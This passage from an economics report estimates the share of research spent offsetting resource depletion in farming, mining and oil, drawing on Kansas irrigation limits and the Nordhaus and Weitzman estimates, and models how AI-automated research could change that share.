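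The effect on income is much less certain. Bill Golden, an economist at Kansas State University, had predicted that farmers would lose money. Golden and Liebsch (2018), in *Monitoring the Impacts of Sheridan County 6 Local Enhanced Management Area*, then collected accounts from volunteers for 2013 to 2016. Maize growers inside the area used 23.1 percent less water than those outside it and harvested 1.2 percent less, but had 4.3 percent more cash flow because they spent less on things like seed and fertiliser. Soybean growers inside had 12.4 percent less cash flow and 14.9 percent lower yields, but they used almost as much water as those outside, so the limits can't explain most of the difference in yield. The sample was evidently small enough for other differences between farms to have a large effect on the results, and these could also explain the gain for maize.

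The farmers' decisions are better evidence that the limits did not hurt them much. When their neighbours adopted a limit in 2018, the Sheridan 6 farmers could have loosened theirs from 55 inches to 66, but they voted to keep it. They have since extended the agreement to 2027. Land prices are weak evidence either way, because Lindamood and Sampson found only five sales of irrigated land inside the area after the limits began.

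The water level in Sheridan 6 used to fall by about 1.5 feet a year and now falls by roughly half a foot, according to Circle of Blue's *Kansas farmers dramatically and profitably pare water for irrigation*. Lambert and colleagues estimate that it would stop falling if farmers pumped about 15,500 acre-feet a year. Their pumping totals imply a further cut of 11 percent, though they put it at 18.7 percent. Either cut would leave pumping 39 to 44 percent lower than in the five years before the limits, which included the 2011 drought. Hendricks told KCUR (2023) that farmers can manage cuts of up to about 25 percent by sprinkling less on each field, but beyond that they have to stop irrigating some fields. The first 24 percent therefore probably cost farmers less than further cuts would.

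### Getting farmers to agree

Farmers have a good reason to pump now, however efficient their equipment is, because a neighbour might pump any water they save. A shared limit removes much of this incentive. The fear of losing saved water is also partly mistaken. According to Golden in *Water conservation efforts also prove to be profitable, study shows* (Melgares, 2023), the Kansas Geological Survey found that the water moves slowly, so most of what a farmer saves is still there years later. Hydrologists can therefore help farmers agree on a limit by measuring the aquifer, but the farmers still have to vote on it.

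Four other areas in Kansas have adopted similar limits, but the southwest, where the water level is falling fastest, has not. On 20 November 2026 the state imposed its own plan there after deciding that the local district had failed to deal with the decline, according to Fortozo's *Action plan issued for southwest Kansas groundwater level declines* (2026). The plan will give every holder of a non-domestic water right a five-year allowance from 2028. Local officials are fighting it, according to the Kansas Press Association's opinion column *For decades, Kansas ignored the water crisis out west* (2026). Kansas has had the power to impose such limits since 1978, so a lack of technology does not explain most of the delay.

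State limits can also be costly. Lindamood and Sampson estimate that after Kansas restricted pumping along Walnut Creek in 1992, land there sold for about 32 percent less than comparable land, though they had few earlier sales to compare. The state order cut the newest water rights most, whereas the Sheridan 6 farmers chose their own cut and shared it evenly.

Unlike the copper mines and oil fields, the aquifer is shared. A mining company that finds a cheaper way to process poor ore can decide how fast to dig it, because it owns the ore. Irrigators draw on the same water, so a better sprinkler or a more profitable crop hybrid can lead them to drain it sooner. Automated research could produce such improvements much faster, and some of them would probably increase pumping in southwest Kansas before 2028.

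If pumping were limited, the same improvements would raise the harvest from a fixed amount of water. Steward and colleagues forecast that if Kansas farmers cut their pumping early, farm output would drop at first and then grow until the 2070s, according to Circle of Blue's *Cut groundwater use from Ogallala Aquifer in Kansas now, benefit later*. The forecast assumes that farmers accept the smaller early harvests and keep getting more crop from each gallon, which will take research.

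## The cases compared, and the bill for the whole economy

Irrigators on the High Plains, Chilean copper miners and American wheat breeders all face conditions that worsen every year, but researchers have measured the burden differently in each industry. The table compares the cases.

| Case | What decays | How fast | Measure and figure | Period | Technology against decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
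| Copper mining, Chile | Ore grade | 1.4% a year, 2010–2024 | Growth: about 3 points a year off output growth | 2000–2014 | Behind |
| Mining, oil and gas, Australia | Ore grades, coal quality, flow from fields | About 4% a year in the 2000s boom | Growth: 2.5 points a year off productivity growth | 1974-75 to 2006-07 | Level |
| Copper exploration, world | Shallow deposits not yet found | Cover over new finds rose from 54 to 202 metres in 50 years | None of the three (cost per discovery up about eightfold) | 30 years to 2025 | Behind |
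| Iron ore, Minnesota | Rich ore | Mostly gone within a few decades | None of the three (real price of iron flat) | 1953–1972 | Ahead, counting furnace savings |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Chilean nitrate | Never ran out | None of the three (energy per tonne of ammonia down by over two thirds) | 1913 to now | Far ahead |
| Oil and gas fields, world | Pressure in the rock | About 8% a year for oil without investment | Investment: about 90% | 2019–2025 | Close, and the lead has changed |
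| Crops, United States | Resistance to pests and disease | A major gene may last 20 years or fail much sooner | Research: about 40% | 2008 | Ahead |
| Irrigation, southwest Kansas | Water level | 1.66 feet a year | None of the three | 30 years to 2025 | Behind |

No case has more than one of the three measures, so the 90 percent for oil and the 40 percent for farm research can't be ranked. If someone asked petroleum engineers how much of their research was for maintenance, they might say 20 percent or 80 percent. The last column is easier to compare across industries, although it rests partly on judgement.

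### Why some cases went better than others

Nitrogen and iron were the successes because producers could switch to something plentiful, air for nitrogen and taconite for iron. Farmers in southwest Kansas have no such option, because bringing in enough water from elsewhere would probably cost more than their maize is worth. Copper is in between, because mines can switch to poorer ore, but the ore after that will be poorer still.

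An improvement is also worth more if it works at many sites. Shale companies can copy each other's well designs and farmers can all plant the same new wheat variety, but copper plants have to adjust their grinding and chemicals to their own ore. Even ordinary good practice spread slowly in Chile, where the best large mine pulled far ahead of the median one. Wheat is the only case where widespread use can destroy an improvement, because planting a resistance gene widely favours any fungus that can overcome it.

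A trial takes about two years for a shale well and ten for a wheat variety, and a copper discovery takes an average of 17.5 years to produce its first metal. Extra research would therefore help shale fields long before it helped new copper mines, even if it were equally effective in both.

Who gains from an improvement depends on who owns the resource. A mining company keeps the savings from a better mill, but Kansas irrigators share their water, so others can use what one of them saves. Wheat rust spreads across borders and has no owner, which is why governments and foundations pay for much of the research on it.

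### The bill in research spending

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much of the world's research goes to maintenance in these industries, so the estimate below is original to this report. Some of its inputs are guesses.

The UN's intellectual property agency put global research and development spending at $2.87 trillion in 2024, close to 2 percent of world GDP (WIPO 2025). The figure is in 2015 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

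Farming has the best sector data. GEMS, an agricultural data centre at the University of Minnesota, estimates that governments and companies spent $109.9 billion on farm and food research in 2021, up from $38 billion in 1980, in 2020 dollars with the same adjustment for local prices. Companies' share rose from 32 to 49 percent. The public half, about $56 billion, is close to the UN's separate figure of $50.4 billion for 2023, which is in 2015 dollars and would be higher in 2020 dollars.

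Dividing $110 billion by $2.87 trillion gives 3.8 percent, which looks about right. Pardey, who directs GEMS, says in Eco-Business' *R&D in agriculture and food declining, experts say* that farming gets about 3 percent of research spending in high-income countries and around a fifth in low-income ones.

There seems to be no comparable world total for mining or for oil and gas. PetroChina, Sinopec and Saudi Aramco together spend about $6 billion a year on research, and all listed energy supply companies, including those in renewables and grids, spend about $80 billion. The estimate assumes $20 billion for oil and gas and $10 billion for mining, though the mining figure is little more than a guess. Both figures are meant to include research by equipment suppliers.

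The maintenance share for farming ranges from 30 percent, about what scientists reported for research not tied to a particular crop or animal, to 60 percent, the top of Pardey's range for the United States. Nobody has asked scientists in the other two sectors for this share, so the range there has to be very wide, from 25 to 90 percent. The low figure is roughly the share of oil and gas investment due to faster decline since the 1980s, based on the IEA's figures, and the high figure is the share that replaces lost output of any kind.

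| Sector | Research spending | Low share | High share | Maintenance research, low | Maintenance research, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and food | $110 billion | 30% | 60% | $33 billion | $66 billion |
| Oil and gas | $20 billion | 25% | 90% | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Mining | $10 billion | 25% | 90% | $2.5 billion | $9 billion |
| All three | $140 billion | | | $40.5 billion | $93 billion |
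| Share of world research | 4.9% | | | 1.4% | 3.2% |

So roughly 1.5 to 3 percent of the world's research goes to keeping output from falling in these three sectors. The 4.9 percent is a ceiling unless the spending figures are too low. They could be, particularly for the Chinese oil companies, whose research would count for more if adjusted for local prices. But even if oil and gas accounted for all $80 billion of energy supply research, mining spent $30 billion on research, and all research in the three sectors went to maintenance, the share would be under 8 percent.

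A larger estimate of world R&D spending would lower the share. Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) reports that WIPO expects $3.4 trillion in 2026, and R&D World's *Tracking global R&D since 1959* (2026) projects $4.43 trillion for the 40 largest research economies. With the R&D World figure, the share would be 0.9 to 2.1 percent.

Farming accounts for 71 to 81 percent of the maintenance research needed across the economy, and most of farming's share responds to adapting pests and changing weather. Offsetting depletion in the strict sense, meaning ore, oil and gas, would take only 0.3 to 0.9 percent of world research. Work on falling water tables and worn-out soil would add a little to that, but nobody has counted it separately.

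Maintenance still occupies many people. Farming News' *FAO unveils new data domain tracking agricultural research and development trends* gives the equivalent of 316,000 full-time researchers in public farm research in 2023, so at the same shares, 95,000 to 190,000 of them would be doing maintenance. The share of farm research that goes to maintenance has probably risen since the 2008 survey. According to GEMS, growth in spending on farm and food research fell by about a third after 2015, and there is no reason to think crop diseases slowed to match.

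The total research bill for the three sectors is between a twelfth and a fifth of the $500 billion a year that oil and gas companies alone invest in replacing lost output.

### What Nordhaus estimated for growth

The other way to scale up to the whole economy is to ask how much faster it would grow if resources did not get scarcer. The best-known answer came out of a dispute over *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to predict that population and industry would collapse within about a century. An updated version in 1992 came to much the same conclusion.

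The Yale economist Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, objected that both versions left out continuing technological progress. Any simple growth model with fixed land and shrinking resources will end in decline if nothing ever improves. He then worked out how much progress would be enough to prevent it:

required productivity growth = (land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × yearly fall in resource use

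The shares are what each input contributes to total income. Nordhaus used 10 percent each for land and natural resources, with population growing by 1 percent a year and resource use falling by 0.5 percent:

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

Productivity in rich countries had grown by 1 to 2 percent a year, several times the 0.25 percent needed. Four fifths of that 0.25 percent comes from population growth, which spreads the same land and resources over more people, and only a fifth comes from the shrinking use of resources.

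The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that resources' share of income stays fixed. If other inputs can't easily replace oil or copper, the share going to oil or copper will rise as they get scarcer, and so will the drag on growth. In the extreme case, where an economy can't do without a resource, output eventually falls as fast as the resource runs down. Nordhaus accepted that theory alone could not rule this out, and turned to detailed studies of each resource.

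For these he compared two versions of the future from 1980 to 2050. In the limited case, resources get scarcer and their prices rise. In the unlimited case, they are available in any quantity at the 1980 price. His example was irrigation water that costs $100 an acre-foot and would normally get more expensive as farmers went further and deeper for it. In the unlimited case, someone discovers how to make unlimited fresh water from the sea for the same $100. The drag is the difference in income between the two futures.

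| Source of drag | Reduction in world output by 2050 | Reduction in yearly growth, 1980–2050 (hundredths of a point) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 15.5 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Land | 3.6% | 5.2 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 4.4 |
| Total | 19.4% | 30.9 |

The total loss of output is slightly less than the sum of the parts because each loss applies to an economy that the others have already made smaller. Nordhaus also considered entropy, the gradual loss of usable energy, which the economist Georgescu-Roegen thought would eventually end human civilisation. Nordhaus set that drag at zero because fuel already accounts for almost all the usable energy that people can run down.

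The estimates come from very different kinds of work. For energy, Nordhaus used a model he had built in the 1970s. For minerals, he and several colleagues modelled copper in detail, found a drag of about one hundredth of a point a year, and added about two hundredths for other minerals. The land figure is land's share of income multiplied by the economy's growth. Nordhaus called the climate figure a compromise between estimates of the damage and estimates of the cost of preventing it, and stressed that the whole table was very tentative.

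In the models behind the table, income per person would have grown by 1.6 percent a year without any drag. The total drag of 30.9 hundredths of a percentage point lowers that to 1.29 percent, about a fifth less. If productivity grows by 1 to 2 percent a year, the total drag equals 15 to 31 percent of that growth. Energy and minerals, the two items that best match resource depletion, account for 18.4 hundredths of a point, or 9 to 18 percent of productivity growth.

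Energy makes up half of the total, and so far it is the least convincing part. In the limited case, energy prices climb steadily from their 1980 level, but in most years since then oil has cost less than it did in 1980, after inflation. The drag could still arrive before 2050, but most of the period has passed with little sign of it.

Nordhaus also examined the slowdown in US labour productivity growth, which was 1.5 percentage points a year lower in 1973–80 than in 1948–73. Studies at the time attributed about a quarter of a point of that drop to depletion. Nordhaus concluded that resources explained only a small part of the slowdown, mainly because mining was less than 3 percent of the American economy. At a 3 percent share, a drag like Australia's 2.5 points a year would lower national growth by about 0.08 points, which limits how much of the slowdown Caron's explanation can account for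 through mining.

### Reading the loss from market prices

Nordhaus had to model the future of each resource. Weitzman's *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* (1999) avoided this by using today's prices. If oil were about to run out with disastrous results, its owners would hold on to it and wait for the price to rise, so oil would already be expensive compared with what it costs to extract. The gap between price and extraction cost, which economists call a scarcity rent, therefore reflects market expectations of future scarcity.

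Weitzman compared the real world with one in which the mines and wells keep delivering this year's quantities at this year's costs forever. Under fairly general assumptions, he proved that the average loss of consumption from living in the real world is:

loss = total scarcity rent ÷ (consumption + net investment)

In 1994 copper sold for $2,330 a tonne, and producing an extra tonne cost about $1,385. That left a rent of $945 on each of the 9.5 million tonnes mined, or $9 billion in total. Rents on the 14 most important minerals came to $341 billion, or 1.5 percent of world income net of depreciation.

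Weitzman then accounted for future technological progress, which makes the world richer than current income suggests. He valued it at about 40 percent of income and added it to the denominator, which reduced the loss to 1.1 percent of consumption a year. He found it hard to see how the loss could be much more than 2 percent. Because the correction for technological progress was around 40 times the one for depletion, he suggested that running out of oil deserves about a fortieth as much worry as whether research works.

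Oil and gas made up 83 percent of the rents. Metals and other non-fuel minerals together came to $27 billion, or about 0.1 percent of income.

The estimate is only as reliable as the prices it uses. Oil was cheap in 1994, at about $15 a barrel, and the same method would give a larger loss in a year of high prices. OPEC also widens the gap between price and cost by holding back supply, which would make the estimated loss too large. If buyers and sellers are wrong about the future, the estimate will be wrong too.

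There seems to be no later estimate of this kind for the whole world, but we can work out an upper limit for copper. Its price reached $12,950 a tonne in 2025, about two and a half times the 1994 price after inflation. At that peak, a year's output of about 23 million tonnes would be worth around $300 billion. Even if mining cost nothing, so that all of this were rent, it would be less than 0.3 percent of a world economy of well over $100 trillion.

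Nordhaus estimated a yearly slowdown in growth and Weitzman an average loss, so comparing them requires a conversion. Weitzman illustrated his result with a 5 percent interest rate and 2 percent growth. At those rates, a permanent loss of 1.1 percent has the same value as a slowdown of about 0.03 points a year. Nordhaus's slowdown of 0.184 points for energy and minerals, if it continued indefinitely, would amount to an average loss of nearly 6 percent.

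The estimates therefore differ by a factor of five or six. This is partly because people in Nordhaus's unlimited world can use as much as they like at the 1980 price, whereas people in Weitzman's can use only today's quantities and so gain less. The rest of the difference is probably because Nordhaus relied on an energy model from a decade of oil shocks and Weitzman on prices from a decade of cheap oil.

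### Why the two routes give different answers

Offsetting depletion in the strict sense takes 0.3 to 0.9 percent of world research by the spending estimate. Measured against growth in income per person of 1.6 percent a year, it takes about 2 percent using Weitzman's figure and about 12 percent using Nordhaus's. Several things push the growth-based figures higher.

Spending figures cover only research aimed at the problem, while the growth estimates include all the improvements needed to make up the loss, including those from other industries, such as better trucks and faster computers. Nearly all the research behind those trucks and computers would have happened even if there were no mines, but some of its benefit still goes to offsetting poorer ore. Depletion can therefore cancel out more of the benefits of research than the spending figures suggest.

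Mining and oil companies also do little research for their size, because they respond to worsening conditions mostly by investing. Under the assumptions above, they and their suppliers account for about 1 percent of world research.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Nordhaus's drag is the damage that remains after the industry's efforts to offset depletion, since it comes from prices that rise despite new methods. Cutting maintenance research would therefore lower its share but could raise the drag. A large drag with a small research share might mean that depletion is hard to fight, or that people aren't trying very hard.

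### Three centuries of flat prices

Some economists think that depletion causes no drag. Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2015), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, collected prices and output for 65 non-renewable resources, and a 2019 revision covers 1700 to 2018. World extraction rose more than 6,000-fold, from about 3.3 million tonnes a year to 21 billion. Most inflation-adjusted prices had no clear trend. Oil and gas were exceptions, with prices rising markedly since the 1970s.

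Nordhaus found that resources became much cheaper over the previous century, but he divided prices by wages, not by the general price level. On this measure, oil and coal fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 from 1880 to 1970, or about 1.6 percent a year. Copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by between 1.6 and 2.4 percent a year over the century to 1989. Output per person in industrial countries has grown by about 1.6 percent a year since 1820, and wages have risen roughly in step. A price that only keeps up with inflation therefore falls against wages at about that rate, so the two sets of figures mostly agree.

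Both have exceptions. The price of standing timber rose by 1.5 percent a year relative to wages from 1910 to 1986, even though trees grow back. Prices of most other resources stopped falling relative to wages around 1970. In a comment published with Nordhaus's paper, Robert Stavins cited Margaret Slade's finding that the prices of many resources fell for decades and then rose. Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that the literature has not settled the question.

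They explain flat prices through the way metals are distributed in the Earth's crust. Rich deposits are rare and small, and poorer ones contain far more metal in total because there is so much more of the rock. In simplified form:

metal available at grade O = δ ÷ O

lowest grade worth mining = e^(−μN)

Here *N* is the number of extraction technologies invented so far, δ measures how plentiful the metal is, and μ measures how far each technology lowers the workable grade. Adding up all the metal above the lowest workable grade gives:

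total metal made available = δ × μ × N

Suppose each major advance halves the lowest workable grade, first from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and then from 0.5 to 0.25. The second advance lowers the grade by half as many percentage points, but that range holds twice as much metal per percentage point, so both advances add the same amount. In an abstract of their work, Stuermer and Schwerhoff describe two exponential trends that cancel out. Research spending has to rise exponentially to reach ever poorer deposits, but the quantity of metal in them also rises exponentially.

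Each new technology therefore adds as much metal as the last one and costs as much to develop. The price settles at:

price = (cost of inventing a machine + cost of building it) ÷ (δ × μ)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so the price stays flat however much the world extracts. Prices would rise and growth would slow if poorer deposits held less extra metal than the formula assumes, and prices would fall if they held more.

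In this model, each machine works only on deposits of a particular grade and is useless once those are empty. Mining companies therefore always need new machines, and mining would stop if extraction research did. Spending on that research grows in proportion to the whole economy. Nearly all of this research is maintenance in the sense that output would fall without it, although some of it also supports rising output.

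We can therefore tell very little from flat prices about how large the maintenance share is. Suppose inventing the machinery costs $10 for each tonne of metal, building it costs $90, and the price stays at $100. If inventing cost $90 and building $10, the price would also stay at $100, but the industry would spend nine times as much on research. Three centuries of steady prices fit either case. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the industry spends on research, and the figure for mining in the estimate above is a guess.

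Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model also makes the drag, as Nordhaus defined it, equal to zero. In his unlimited world, resources stay available at a constant price, and this is the normal case in their model. A country could therefore devote a large part of its research to extraction forever and still have no measurable drag.

The model may not fit well. It assumes that once the right machine exists, digging out a tonne of metal costs the same at every grade, so poorer ore makes only the research harder. But Chilean mines used 51.5 percent more energy per tonne of copper in 2024 than in 2010, partly because the ore was poorer. The evidence that each advance achieves less is also thin. Schwerhoff and Stuermer point out that the average grade of copper mines has fallen more slowly as technology progressed, and they assume that research spending did not shrink. But the fall would also slow if poorer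 rock holds more metal, because miners would have less need to move on to the next grade.

### Metal trapped in ordinary rock

How long prices can stay flat depends on what very low-grade rock is like. By Schwerhoff and Stuermer's figures, the crust holds about 1.5 million billion tonnes of copper, while reserves are 0.8 billion tonnes. Even if output grew by 2 percent a year, the copper in the crust would last 483 years.

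The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1979 that nearly all the copper in the Earth's crust is out of reach in practice. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, mostly compounds with sulfur, which grinding and flotation can separate from the waste. At very low concentrations, single copper atoms instead replace other atoms inside the crystals of common rock. The only way to get them out is to break down the rock chemically, which would take far more energy. Skinner called the concentration below which this happens the mineralogical barrier, and for copper it is usually put at around 0.1 percent.

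If he was right, copper is distributed in two humps, one of ordinary ore and a much larger one of nearly useless rock, with little in between. The amount of copper would then not keep rising smoothly as the grade falls, and the two exponentials would stop cancelling once miners reached the far side of the first hump. Schwerhoff and Stuermer allow for such a sudden break, after which the economy settles on a new growth path with different prices.

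Whether the barrier exists is still disputed. Michael Gerst tested the idea in 2008 with data on copper deposits mined over the previous 200 years, and could neither confirm nor reject it. His data fitted a smooth distribution across the grades already mined, but nobody has mined the grades where the barrier would be. Robert Gordon and colleagues defended the idea in 2007 in an exchange with economists who were more optimistic about future supply.

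Chile's average ore grade was 0.62 percent in 2024. If it keeps falling by 1.4 percent a year, it will reach 0.1 percent in about 130 years. At the same rate, falling to 0.1 percent from 0.41 percent, the grade of the typical new open-pit discovery, would take about a century. Both times would be shorter if demand grew faster, or if better mining methods made it profitable to mine poorer rock sooner.

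## What automating research does to the share

Until now people have done nearly all the research on poorer ore, declining wells and evolving pests. If AI systems take over most of the work, there could soon be many times more research. Depletion could speed up too, because a faster-growing economy uses more copper, gas and water. The simple model below compares the two effects. It is original to this report but starts from a standard equation in growth economics.

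### How research turns into growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether the same amount of research still produces as much progress as it used to. They divided productivity growth by research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. According to their 2017 working paper, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell by almost half, so growth per unit of research dropped by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

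The equation behind this result, with one extra exponent (λ) that some economists add, is:

g = c × R^λ × T^(−β)

Here *g* is the yearly growth of technology, *R* is the amount of research, *T* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to the amount of research. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises growth by only 41 percent, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

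The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 3.4 for the US economy and 0.2 for computer chips. If λ is 1, then after the level of technology doubles, the next percent of growth takes about 10.6 times as much research for the economy and 15 percent more for chips. Other ways of adjusting for wages, in the paper's online appendix (2019), give a β of about 2.5 for the economy and 1.5 to 1.6 for US farming.

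For wheat yields alone, β is 3.7 or 6.8, depending on which research counts. Part of that may reflect research that maintains yields rather than raising them. Bloom and colleagues include crop-protection research in the effort but count only yield growth as the result, so research that prevents a loss looks unproductive.

Economists don't agree on a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 and test 0.75, and they note that λ may be lower when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, because more work is duplicated. Automation would expand research very suddenly, so most of the examples here use 0.5, which is a guess.

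Now add the depletion drag, δ. Productivity grows by g − δ, and the maintenance share *s* is the fraction of research that could cancel the drag on its own. That fraction produces growth of s^λ × g, so:

s^λ × g = δ, which gives s = (δ ÷ g)^(1/λ)

If λ is 1, offsetting a drag equal to 40 percent of growth takes 40 percent of the research. If λ is 0.5, the same 40 percent of research offsets a drag equal to 63 percent of growth, because a small research effort loses proportionally less to duplication than a large one.

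The formula counts maintenance research as though it came first, when each project adds the most. Counting it last, after all the frontier-widening research, would raise the same 40 percent to 86 percent, so when λ is below 1 the share depends partly on the order of counting. The order also matters for the economy as a whole. With maintenance counted first and a λ of 0.5, offsetting Nordhaus's drag from energy and minerals, about 12 percent of growth, would take only 1.3 percent of research, not far above the 0.3 to 0.9 percent estimated from spending figures.

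### A tenfold jump

If research rises *M*-fold and the drag rises *k*-fold, technology at first grows M^λ times as fast, and the share becomes:

new share = s × k^(1/λ) ÷ M

Starting from 40 percent, the figure for US farm research, a tenfold increase in research gives these shares:

| Rise in the drag (*k*) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Twofold | 16% | 10% | 8% |
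| Threefold | 36% | 17% | 12% |

With ten times as much research, the share stays at 40 percent if *k* equals M^λ, which is 3.2 for a λ of 0.5 and 10 for a λ of 1. The less well research adds up (the lower λ is), the less extra depletion it takes to cancel out a research boom. At a λ of 0.5, a tripling of the drag would offset nearly all of the benefit.

Mining starts with a higher maintenance share. In Australia from the 1970s to the 2000s, the drag from depletion was about as large as technical progress, so by this formula close to 100 percent of the research effort was maintenance. Ten times as much research would cut that share to 10 percent if the drag stayed the same and to 40 percent if it doubled.

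### Why the drop fades

A one-time jump in research lowers the share only for a while. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so *T* rises and each further percent takes more research. Growth can stay steady only if R^λ rises as fast as T^β, and that condition fixes the long-run growth rate:

g = λ × n ÷ β

Here *n* is the yearly growth rate of research. The amount of research does not appear in the formula. If research jumps tenfold and then grows at its old rate, technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its growth rate gradually returns to what it was before.

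The next table shows the example sector after the jump. It assumes that λ is 0.5 and that research grows by 4.3 percent a year, the US average since the 1930s, both before and after the jump.

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology, compared with before | Share, drag unchanged | Share, drag doubled | Share, drag tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 4% | 16% | 36% |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 8% | 32% | 72% |
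| 20 | 1.8 times | 12% | 49% | over 100% |
| 30 | 1.6 times | 16% | 66% | over 100% |
| 50 | 1.3 times | 24% | 94% | over 100% |
| Long run | the same | 40% | over 100% | over 100% |

With a doubled drag, the share returns to 40 percent after about 15 years and passes 100 percent after about 55, which means that productivity falls even if every researcher works on preventing it. If λ is 1, technology speeds up more at first but also slows down sooner. With an unchanged drag, the share would be 17 percent after ten years and 30 percent after 30.

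Only lastingly faster growth of research lowers the share for good:

long-run share = s × (k × old n ÷ new n)^(1/λ)

If research grew by 8.6 percent a year instead of 4.3, the share would settle at 10 percent. If the drag also doubled, the share would settle at 40 percent again. So if faster research growth makes the economy use up its resources proportionally faster, the long-run share stays the same.

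AI could raise *n* for quite some time. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) cites an estimate that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. At that rate, a constant budget buys 32 percent more AI research each year, and technology would eventually grow about six times as fast as before. The long-run share would then be about 1 percent, and the drag could rise sixfold before the share returned to 40 percent.

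That is the best case, because it assumes that chips keep improving and that AI can do every part of a research project, including the parts done in a field or at a drill rig. The research effort behind chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 just to hold the pace of improvement steady.

Agricultural economists dispute the equation. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) accept that growth per unit of research has fallen, by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005 on their own measure, but they don't think this shows that ideas are harder to find. In the equation above, research raises productivity immediately and permanently. Most farm studies instead use models like the one from Ortiz-Bobea's team, in which a flat research budget eventually goes entirely to maintenance even though each dollar stays as productive as ever.

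The two models give the same answer for the long run, since productivity keeps growing in both only if research does, but they differ greatly over the decades in between. If a flat research budget in the farm model jumped tenfold and stayed there, productivity would rise by less than 1 percent in the first ten years. Growth would reach about 5 percent a year in the third decade, drop to 1 percent in the fifth and then stop, with farms a little over three times as productive as at the start. A tenfold jump is far outside the experience the model is based on, so the sizes of these gains are rough. The delay matters more here, because if drag increased immediately, the extra research would not offset it for 20 years.

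A constant β is also a simplification. Bloom and colleagues found that, in two kinds of cancer data, research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then less productive. They suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first. Flotation and shale drilling look like such fields. If automated research opens more of them, the share could stay low for much longer than in the table.

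### Research that has to wait for the physical world

AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person days. This work needs only computers, but developing a new way to treat copper ore also requires rock samples, laboratory tests and a small pilot plant.

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks that it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. If 30 percent of a project is physical work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the other 70 percent *A* times as fast, then:

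speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ A)

An AI that is ten times as fast makes the whole project 2.7 times as fast. One that is a hundred times as fast makes it 3.26 times as fast, and no AI can speed it up by more than 3.33 times. With *M* at 3.3 instead of 10, and λ at 0.5, the 40 percent share falls to 12 percent if the drag is unchanged but rises to 48 percent if the drag doubles. If the drag increased by more than about 80 percent, the sector would spend a larger share on maintenance than it did before AI.

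The limit of 3.33 assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of physical testing. Researchers with very cheap analysis could instead design fewer and better tests. Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for partly automated economies that can be applied to a laboratory:

gain = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *f* is the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and σ measures how easily doing more of the other tasks can make up for them. With *f* at 0.3, the gain is the same 3.33 if there is no substitution, about 6 if σ is one third and 11 if σ is one half. For labour and capital in the US economy, they cite a plausible range for σ of 0.45 to 0.87, but nobody knows whether thinking can replace drilling as easily as machines replace workers. The answer surely varies by field. An oil company can run a simulated reservoir thousands of times, while a breeder can't simulate a strain of rust that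 has not evolved yet.

Robots could also raise the limit. Suppose that 20 of the 30 points are work that people do by hand, such as taking samples and building test rigs, and 10 are waiting for something to grow, dissolve or flow. Robots that work around the clock might do the manual part three times as fast, which would raise the limit from 3.3 to 6. If simulation then halved the number of tests, the limit would be 12. That is more than the tenfold increase in the tables, so the limit of 3.3 should not be treated as fixed. These numbers are illustrative, however, and the speedup would require many robots. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, and they expect prices to fall as use expands but can't say by how much.

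Unlike manual work, waiting delays research results without limiting how much research can be done. With enough land and staff, a breeder could test ten times as many wheat varieties in the same season. But waiting would still delay the results by ten years or more, and the losses that the extra research is meant to offset would continue in the meantime.

Research may also become harder to split up as more researchers are added. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the usual growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The paper it describes finds this implausible, though its author still expects automated R&D to cause a technological explosion. In the model above, λ would fall as *M* rises. If λ were 0.5 for the first tenfold increase in *M*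 and 0.25 for the next, technological progress would speed up 3.2-fold and then only a further 1.8-fold.

A tenfold increase in *M* is a reasonable order of magnitude, at least for the supply of researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, based on a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers in 2018. The world has much more hardware than in 2023, but much of it is used for other things, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by more than a factor of ten.

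Automation will multiply research by different amounts in different sectors, and that alone changes the economy-wide share that goes to maintenance. Farming, mining, and oil and gas account for about 5 percent of the world's research. If research there grew 3.3-fold and all other research tenfold, the three sectors would fall to 1.7 percent of the total, so maintenance in them could take at most that much of the world's research. The economy-wide maintenance share would then fall because research had grown faster in fields like software and mathematics, so the decline would be weak evidence about whether copper was getting harder to produce.

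### How much faster depletion could go

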